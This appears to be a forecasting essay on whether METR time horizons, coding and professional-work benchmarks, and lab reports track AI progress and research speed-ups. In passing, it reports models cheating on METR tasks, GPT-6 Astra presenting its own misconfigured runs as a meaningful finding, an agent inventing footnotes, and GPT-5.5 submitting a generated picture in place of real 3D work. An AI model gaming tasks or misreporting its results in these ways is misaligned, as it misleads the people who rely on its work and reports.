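|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, the choice of scoring rule makes a difference of 20 months of progress.

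None of the rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR also thinks the cheating rate depends partly on how prompts and instructions are worded, not just on the model.

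METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is sensible for a safety assessment, but a forecaster can't use the judgment as new evidence for the trend because it already relies partly on the trend.

### New tasks in November

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work-week, and that the task horizon is doubling roughly every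 3.6 months.

This is the best evidence so far for choosing between METR's earlier growth rates. The faster rate implied a work-week horizon in December 2026 and the slower one in June 2027, so a work-week by November favours the faster rate. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a work-month a little over seven months later, around the middle of 2027.

However, the comparison is between two different sets of tasks, and METR's previous change of tasks moved some models' horizons by more than half. In the update, METR also tested skills that are hard to express as a horizon. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

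### How good are the human times?

A time horizon can be only as accurate as the human times used to calculate it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks in the January suite and used an expert's estimate instead. Such estimates can be inaccurate. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, recalled hearing that on some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

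Guesses about task length are most common among the longest tasks, so they could distort the trend as well as individual horizons. If METR has overestimated how long the hardest tasks take, recent models look too capable compared with older ones, and progress appears to speed up. Kwa, writing for METR, credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that METR could be misjudging the 2025 acceleration for this reason.

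In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons were less robust, since a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress at the faster rate. METR's averages also leave out people who failed a task, and including them raised horizons by 28 to 47%.

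METR may have given the hardest tasks to its most skilled people. Those tasks would then appear shorter than they are for everyone else, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. This possible bias remains untested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check it.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that leading models had time horizons between one and four hours in 2025, and that the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Many of these tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, and METR had published descriptions of them. A developer that trained heavily on similar problems could lengthen its models' horizons without making them much better at anything else, even if it didn't intend to game the measure.

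The exponential trend is not a near-automatic result of METR's S-shaped curve, although the essay also suggested it might be. A METR researcher replied that very different curves give the same trend, and another reader found much the same with a method that assumes no particular shape. But Kwa agreed that the limited number and range of tasks is one of the measure's main weaknesses.

### Which curve to extend

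Even perfect measurements would leave open how to extend them. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to results from the January suite. The "linear" curve assumes a constant doubling time. The quadratic and power-law curves both bend upwards, so the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the saturating curve levels off. All four fitted the past about equally well, but they give very different forecasts:

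| Curve | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

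The dates appear to count all of the roughly 720 hours in a month, because a doubling time of 4.3 months would give earlier dates if only working hours counted. The linear curve would reach a work-month of 167 hours about nine months sooner. The choice among the three curves that keep rising moves the one-month date by 10 months and the 125-year date by 31 months. The 31-month difference matters to anyone who thinks an Automated Coder needs a 125-year horizon.

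Kwa replied that METR has data going back to 2019, which some of these curves would fit badly. When the analysis was repeated with the older models included, the curves still fitted about equally well, although no smooth curve fitted the change of pace around 2024 well. METR's own tests, which had a narrower aim, showed that exponential growth fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and without one a small change in the data can move the predicted ceiling enormously.

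There is a theoretical reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth eventually. An AI that could do anything people can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. Kwa calls this a good argument, but it gives no indication of when growth should become faster than exponential. When the reanalysis fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, the data hardly changed the date implied by the initial assumptions.

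The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is slightly below the reanalysis's 95% interval for constant growth, 3.7 to 5.1 months. That could be an early sign that growth is speeding up, or a result of the change in tasks.

The reanalysis also found that the 80% horizon depends heavily on whether it is calculated for tasks of average difficulty or across all tasks, a choice that hardly affects the 50% horizon. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. An agent might have an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, a 99% chance on an easier one, and a 17% chance on one that is harder by the same amount. If half the tasks of that length are the easier kind and half the harder kind, the agent will succeed on only 58% of them. Reaching 80% across all tasks therefore requires much shorter ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis put the 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of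 average difficulty and 0.8 minutes across all tasks. METR's figure was 15 minutes.

Kwa and Barry agreed that success across all tasks is the right measure, but said that METR's method already comes close to it. Barry's model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that errors in the guessed human times had shown up in the reanalysis as real differences in difficulty. The dispute matters for anyone who needs reliable AI because, on the linear curve, the one-month horizon at 80% success arrives in February 2029 by one definition and October 2030 by the other.

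### Is difficulty a number of hours?

Some critics doubt that hours are a sensible unit of difficulty. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* notes that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Tasks can be difficult because they require physical effort, calculation, persuasion or a new idea, and the essay argues that there is no reason to expect AI to improve at all of these together. It compares forecasting transformative AI from METR's tasks to predicting the Moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records.

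A commenter replied that nobody has a good theory of why a lower training loss improves so many skills either, yet the pattern has been useful. This argument supports using the trend to forecast performance on more software tasks. It gives weaker support to forecasts about inventing new science, because METR's tasks include almost no scientific invention.

Even within software, the same proportional increase in task length doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian compared how hard METR's tasks were for AI with how long they took people. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and Claude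 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, so models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024. Some of the growth measured in those years may have required unusually little improvement. The growth since then has come from the range where longer tasks are harder.

A broader version of the objection is that AI capability has no natural scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that a claim such as "AI is improving exponentially" needs units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, and that no measure of AI capability has them. In an example from a comment on *How to game the METR plot*, OpenAI's o3 scored 66% on METR's tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%. That is a difference of nine percentage points, but Opus 4.5's time horizon, measured in hours, was roughly three times as long as o3's.

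Both descriptions are correct. Hours are the more useful unit for a forecaster who wants to know how much human work an agent could take over. But exponential growth in hours doesn't show that AI is becoming exponentially more intelligent.

### Kwa's cautions

Kwa thinks many people overstate the precision of time horizons and infer too much from them. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to more than twenty, and Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. It therefore means little when a new model beats the record by 10 or 20%.

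A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that people can hand over all shorter tasks, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length, which is more than METR's whole suite contains. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation either, because an agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

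Human time isn't always a good guide to difficulty for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, and Kwa doesn't know why.

He is most cautious about horizons of months or years, which forecasts of transformative AI depend on. All of METR's original tasks are self-contained, but most human projects of that length involve other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. METR's tasks can't show which, because none involves repeated exchanges with a person.

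Kwa still defends the growth rate because errors in the human completion times have little effect on it when task lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000. This argument is convincing for the years METR has measured, and ErnestScribbler's results support it, but it doesn't justify assuming that the same growth rate will hold for projects that take years.

### Did longer horizons cost more?

Longer horizons would be less impressive if they came from heavy spending on computing power. METR usually lets an agent use computing power until its performance stops improving, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the cost might be growing faster than the horizons. In that case, AI could reach a one-month horizon long before anyone could afford to use it for tasks of that length.

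METR's evaluation of GPT-5 seemed to support this worry. It charted how each agent's horizon grew with the amount spent on a task, and it priced human experts at about $120 an hour. At their most economical, agents cost between 40 cents and $40 for each hour of human work they could replace. Reaching their full horizons cost far more, about $120 an hour for GPT-5 and $350 for o3. But METR estimated these two models' prices from those of o1, which was older and unusually expensive.

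Those hourly costs are also misleading, because a two-hour horizon depends partly on successes at much longer tasks. The spending limit must be high enough for those longer tasks, so dividing it by two hours overstates the cost of two-hour tasks. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its successful attempts at tasks of that length cost a median of $1.29.

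In METR's records of individual attempts, when recent models succeeded at tasks close to their 50% horizon, the computing cost about 3% as much as human labour, and this share did not rise as horizons grew. Capping spending at a thirty-second of the human cost hardly slowed progress, as the horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months with or without the cap. The costs are estimates based on token counts and average prices, and agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks. But these errors would have to grow over time to hide a rise in computing's cost relative to human labour.

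At least until early 2026, then, computing stayed cheap relative to human labour as horizons grew, but the cost of each task still rises with its length. At $120 an hour, a month of human work costs about $20,000, so computing at 3% of that costs $600. With a 50% chance of success, a buyer would need two attempts on average, so computing would cost about 6% of the human cost if failures cost as much as successes. Someone also has to check whether each attempt worked. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the task, two checks add 20% of the human cost, more than three times the computing cost.

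## Do benchmark scores track useful work?

Checking an agent's work is easy when a program can do it, and most of the scores behind the capability trends come from tasks that a program can check. Employers and clients judge work by whether it is good enough to use. If scores rise faster than the share of work that people would accept, forecasts based on those scores will predict transformative AI too early.

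### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 real issues (mostly bug reports) from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the project's code, and automated tests decide whether it succeeded. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects judged whether they would accept such changes into the official code. They reviewed 265 passing changes written by five models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, without knowing which were which.

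The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how subjective code review can be. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. Even on this more generous scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

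Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't fix the original problem. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable changes barely rose, but many more changes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. In this small sample, the acceptance rate seems to have risen later than the test score.

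The study doesn't settle whether the gap is growing, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. The maintainers' score rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' score rose faster than the automated score.

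The models also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might prevent many of the complaints about style, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. On the other hand, the maintainers didn't penalize the models for leaving new tests out of their changes. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and the gap may be quite different for late-2026 models.

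### Professional documents

Few occupations have anything like a software test. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a set of about 1,300 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of American GDP. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), experts used detailed rubrics to compare models' legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans with those of human professionals.

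Models caught up with the professionals within months. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho observed in February that GPT-5.2 had matched them, yet AI's economic effects remained muted. Slow adoption by firms could also explain the muted effects, so Ho tested AI agents more directly by giving them three tasks from his own work.

All three attempts failed. Claude Code rebuilt the website for Epoch's GATE model, but many of the new version's predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted a newsletter article that, even after about forty comments, had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the text of an article into a publishing platform and then made up the footnotes. Ho had chosen tasks he expected to be difficult and spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each, so this is a much smaller and less controlled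 test than GDPval. Still, GDPval probably leaves out something that jobs require if a model can match experts across 44 occupations on it and yet invent footnotes while copying a document.

Familiarity with the public tasks may also raise GDPval scores. Mercor's *OTS held out GDPval leaderboard* compares results on the original tasks with results on an extended version that Mercor keeps private:

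| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Harder private tasks might explain why all five scores dropped, but they wouldn't easily explain why Fable 5 was the weakest on the public tasks and the strongest on the private ones. Mercor sells expert-made tasks to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that public tests are inadequate, but the reversal is a good reason not to rank strong models by their public scores.

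Another way to avoid the ceiling is to rate models against each other. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 the top rating, 1932, on a version of GDPval that works this way. Such a rating can keep rising indefinitely, but it doesn't show how much of the work a client would pay for.

### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index measures useful work more directly. It has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and count it as a success only if a client would accept it as at least equally good.

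The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. In mid-2026, HRD's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the figure had "barely moved". Then in July, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that an initial figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects. The model would still have reached 14.6% if it had failed all the rest.

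Better models and a better setup both contributed to the jump. The new agents could operate more than 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. However, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had the same setup, except that Opus 4.8 could spend up to $50 per project and Fable 5 up to $150. The Center for AI Safety set both limits high enough that few projects would reach them, so most of the difference between 8.3% and 15.8% probably comes from the models.

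Agents' Last Exam, developed at the University of California, Berkeley, tests AI agents on long professional tasks with verifiable results. Models initially scored below 25% overall and averaged 2.6% on the hardest tasks, according to The College Fix's *Far from human level*. GPT-5.5 led with 24.0%. Gemini 4 Carbon now leads with 45.9%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Some of the rise may be due to the change of version. Version 1.1 has 122 public tasks.

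### Epoch's standard for an employee

Epoch AI is well placed to compare benchmark scores with real work because it maintains a capabilities index and can test models on its own staff's work. On 17 November 2026, it published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch staff do in their jobs. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the index, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

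In an October round of such tests, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research project design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

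In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the task requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. They warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to taking over these tasks, because the models may have met the easier requirements. The models' work on every task would have needed revision or a fresh start if a person had submitted it.

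Some of the failures would be easy to miss. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A manager who trusted the report would have been worse off than one who received nothing. Fable 5.1 made a more visible mistake when it crammed too much information into a chart, despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from.

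The top score on the capabilities index rose from 169 to 174 between the two rounds, but the verdict stayed the same. The rounds were only a few weeks apart, though, and a pass-or-fail verdict can hide considerable improvement. Epoch also dropped a simple charting task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always look difficult, however much of the job AI has taken over.

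### Why scores run ahead

Benchmark designers need tests they can run quickly and often, so they favour tidy tasks with answers that a program can check. Ho compares this to searching under a streetlight. Even for software, such tests can pass bad solutions or fail good ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that issues and tests in open-source projects were part of a long conversation between people, and that a test written for one solution may reject other good ones. Such rejections seem fairly rare in SWE-bench Verified. METR's maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

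Using AI as the judge doesn't yet solve the problem. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for freelance projects and adjusted it until its overall success rate for older models matched the rate from human judges. The AI judge then gave success rates of 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, two to three times the rates people gave them. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, but its error grew as the models improved. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, although its 3D model was crude. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which AI agents are still bad at.

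Models also lack context that people pick up at work. An employee knows which mistakes annoyed the last client and how the boss likes a chart to look. People can write much of this down, and Ho expects that giving a model his preferences won't be very hard. But they have to notice that the information matters, and they often can't say what they want until they see a version they dislike.

Small errors add up over a long project. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 36% of 20-step projects without an error. At 90% per step it completes 12%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so real projects succeed more often than these figures imply. The effect is still visible in Agents' Last Exam, where Gemini 4 Carbon averages 77.4% with partial credit but fully passes only 45.9% of the tasks.

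Models differ far more when they have to work for a whole day. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models on simulated nine-hour days with changing responsibilities and company rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 models completed fewer than 20%.

On the Remote Labor Index, however, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided against calculating time horizons for the index. So METR's trend may be a poor guide to remote work in general.

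Training probably widens the gap between kinds of work, because developers can train models most intensively on skills that a computer can check. Coding is also a larger market than writing. Ho cites about 1.7 million American software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, compared with around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Scores on a benchmark of the skills that developers train hardest will rise faster than models' average ability across the skills that employers need.

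### Late, then fast

Benchmark scores can also understate gains in usefulness. In the 20-step project, an improvement from 90% to 99% reliability per step would look small on a benchmark that tests single steps, but it would raise the share of flawless projects from 12% to 82%. Usefulness can therefore lag behind scores for years and then rise faster than they do.

Something like this may be happening on the Remote Labor Index. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% multiplied the odds of success by about seven. Another increase by the same factor would bring the success rate to 58%. This isn't a forecast, because the improved setup contributed to the first rise and can't be introduced twice, but it shows how quickly a very low success rate can stop being reassuring.

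Scores on other practical tests have also risen quickly. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows by the software company Zapier, the best score rose from 28.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, according to eChai Ventures. Engineers have also used AI agents to complete very large software projects, including rewriting whole programs in another programming language. These rewrites are unusually easy to check because engineers can compare the new program's behavior with the old one's. But they are also real work with real customers, so easily checked work isn't necessarily a small or unimportant part of the economy.

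In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI, which he defines as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He finds its remaining weaknesses harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. This is consistent with Epoch's October results, since misreading an experiment is a subtler error than making up a citation.

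A benchmark trend can still help forecast useful work if the gap between scores and usefulness is stable. If a benchmark score rises by 30 points a year and the acceptance rate stays 24 points lower, acceptance will reach any given level about ten months after the score does. Similarly, if the time horizon for real work is 33 times shorter than the one inferred from benchmarks, as in Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal data, it is about five doublings behind. At one doubling every 131 days, that delays a forecast by 22 months.

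A growing gap causes a longer delay than a constant one. If acceptance rises by 20 points a year while the score rises by 30, a score that starts at 40% will reach 85% in a year and a half, but acceptance, starting 24 points lower, will take almost three and a half years. The delay is then about two years instead of ten months, and it is longer for higher targets. METR's best estimate of the difference in growth rates was close to 10 points a year, although the data are also compatible with no difference.

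How much the gap matters also depends on which work has to be automated. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that a general benchmark shouldn't choose tasks by their share of GDP, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where very capable models pay off most. Their benchmark, on which the best model scores 12%, covers fields such as chip design, biology and AI research and omits government, real estate and insurance. That selection is better suited to forecasting the automation of research than of jobs in general.

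### Measuring the gap

The most useful new evidence would be a repeat of METR's review with models from late 2026. If maintainers accepted AI-written changes that pass the tests about as often as they accepted human-written ones, the gap would have closed for this kind of work. Including a few more models and projects would also show whether acceptance is really rising more slowly than the test score.

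For the Remote Labor Index, running an older model such as Claude Opus 4.6 in the July setup would show how much of the jump came from the second agent and the larger budgets. For GDPval, developers' progress on private tasks would be more informative than another record score on the public ones.

Acceptance rates leave out the human effort needed to turn a rejected result into a usable one. METR suggests comparing how long AI agents and people take to produce a finished code change, including rounds of review. This comparison would also help explain why experienced developers in METR's early-2025 trial worked more slowly with AI, even though the best models at the time could resolve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues by themselves.

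In February, Ho gave AI an even chance of rebuilding the GATE website properly by late 2027, publishing an article across both platforms by mid-2028, and writing an article he would use, after two rounds of comments, by around the end of 2028. He gave each task only a 5 to 10% chance of success by the end of 2026. If models manage all three tasks well before the even-chance dates, useful work is catching up with the benchmarks faster than he expected.

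## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Forecasts that depend on AI speeding up its own development need to start from today's speed-up. The figures published in 2026 range from no significant effect at one company to a more than 45-fold rise in code per engineer at another, largely because they measure different things. Some measure how much AI raises individual workers' productivity, and others measure the share of research AI does. The overall speed-up in AI progress is the hardest to measure, because it depends on how fast the same company would have moved without AI.

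### A trial in which AI slowed people down

A randomised trial is the standard way to find out what would have happened without AI, and METR ran one in the first half of 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and each task was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. Listing the tasks in advance mattered because some earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, which AI can increase without getting more work done.

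Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers a 38% reduction.

This was a hard setting for AI because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The developers also mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old models. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026. The developers' mistake about their own speed is more relevant, because several later estimates of uplift come from asking people how much AI helps them.

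METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The following February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had reduced completion times by 18% (an uplift of about 1.22) for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% (about 1.04) for the newcomers. Both groups' intervals include zero effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted substantial savings.

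METR considers its own results unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who joined, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

Such omissions can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI cuts three of them to one hour each and shortens the others by 4%. If the developer withholds those three, the trial will measure an uplift of 1.04, but the true uplift is 1.42.

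Timing tasks has also become difficult, since developers now often work on something else while an agent runs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still concludes that recent models speed developers up materially. METR is considering trials with fixed tasks and has looked for methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. METR's *Notes* describes one attempt, in which Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the time saved.

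### Inside Anthropic

AI companies can observe their own researchers at work, but they have no comparison group working without AI. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

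Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had more serious doubts about the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

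Time saved can also exaggerate the value of the work. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic cites this as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have been done. If the fixes weren't worth four years of an engineer's time, AI didn't add four years' worth of research.

Claude's research judgement has improved, but the evidence for this is harder to interpret. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and had Claude models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, with access to the session's outcome, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

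Anthropic's August risk report described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos and did not plan to release it. Anyone who judges the pace of research from released models could therefore notice an acceleration late.

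A month later, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

Going from 1% to 26% takes 4.7 doublings, or one every five to six weeks. Two more doublings would bring the share to 104%, so that pace can't last. The share also doesn't directly measure the speed-up. If Claude did its 26% instantly and gave no other help, Amdahl's law would imply a speed-up of 1.35. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead. It could also be smaller if Claude mostly leads work that wasn't delaying progress.

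### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

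In an interview a few weeks later, however, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He used the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than AI that improves itself without people.

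Both accounts could be true, since AI might do a great deal of useful work at Google DeepMind while chips or human decisions still limit how fast research moves. A faster release schedule is also weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can release more models with a smaller improvement in each. The October report deserves more weight on speed because it compared capabilities with a past trend.

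But a steady trend doesn't rule out a modest speed-up. The best reasoning models have been gaining about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If AI made progress 1.2 times as fast, they would gain an extra 1.4 points in six months, which is well within the uncertainty of Epoch's projections.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must be if they produce eight times as much code. His simplest model is

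researcher uplift = M^β

where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and AI helps with nothing except code, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes a middling elasticity of substitution between code and other research work, such as planning experiments, but a different elasticity would hardly change the answer. If code is a poor substitute for the other work, researchers who code faster will spend less time coding. Their code output could then have risen eightfold only if AI made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers who code faster will spend more time coding, so a much smaller gain in coding speed explains the same output.

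These two effects almost cancel because of a coincidence. For small changes in the elasticity, the effect on uplift is proportional to

(ln M)² / 2 − ln M

which is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 is very close to that.

Anthropic's more recent figure is not. By the third quarter of 2026, the company's engineers were contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Infobae's report on its October securities filing. The last column below applies Kwa's equations to that number:

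| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed at 8× output | Time spent coding at 8× output | Uplift at 8× output | Uplift at 45× output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 | 12.2 |

With 45 times as much code, the uplift could be anywhere from about 4 to 12, so code volume no longer gives a useful estimate without data on how researchers spend their time. The middle row implies that the researchers became more than twice as productive in one quarter, which seems unlikely. More of the new code may be of little value, or the two counts may cover different code.

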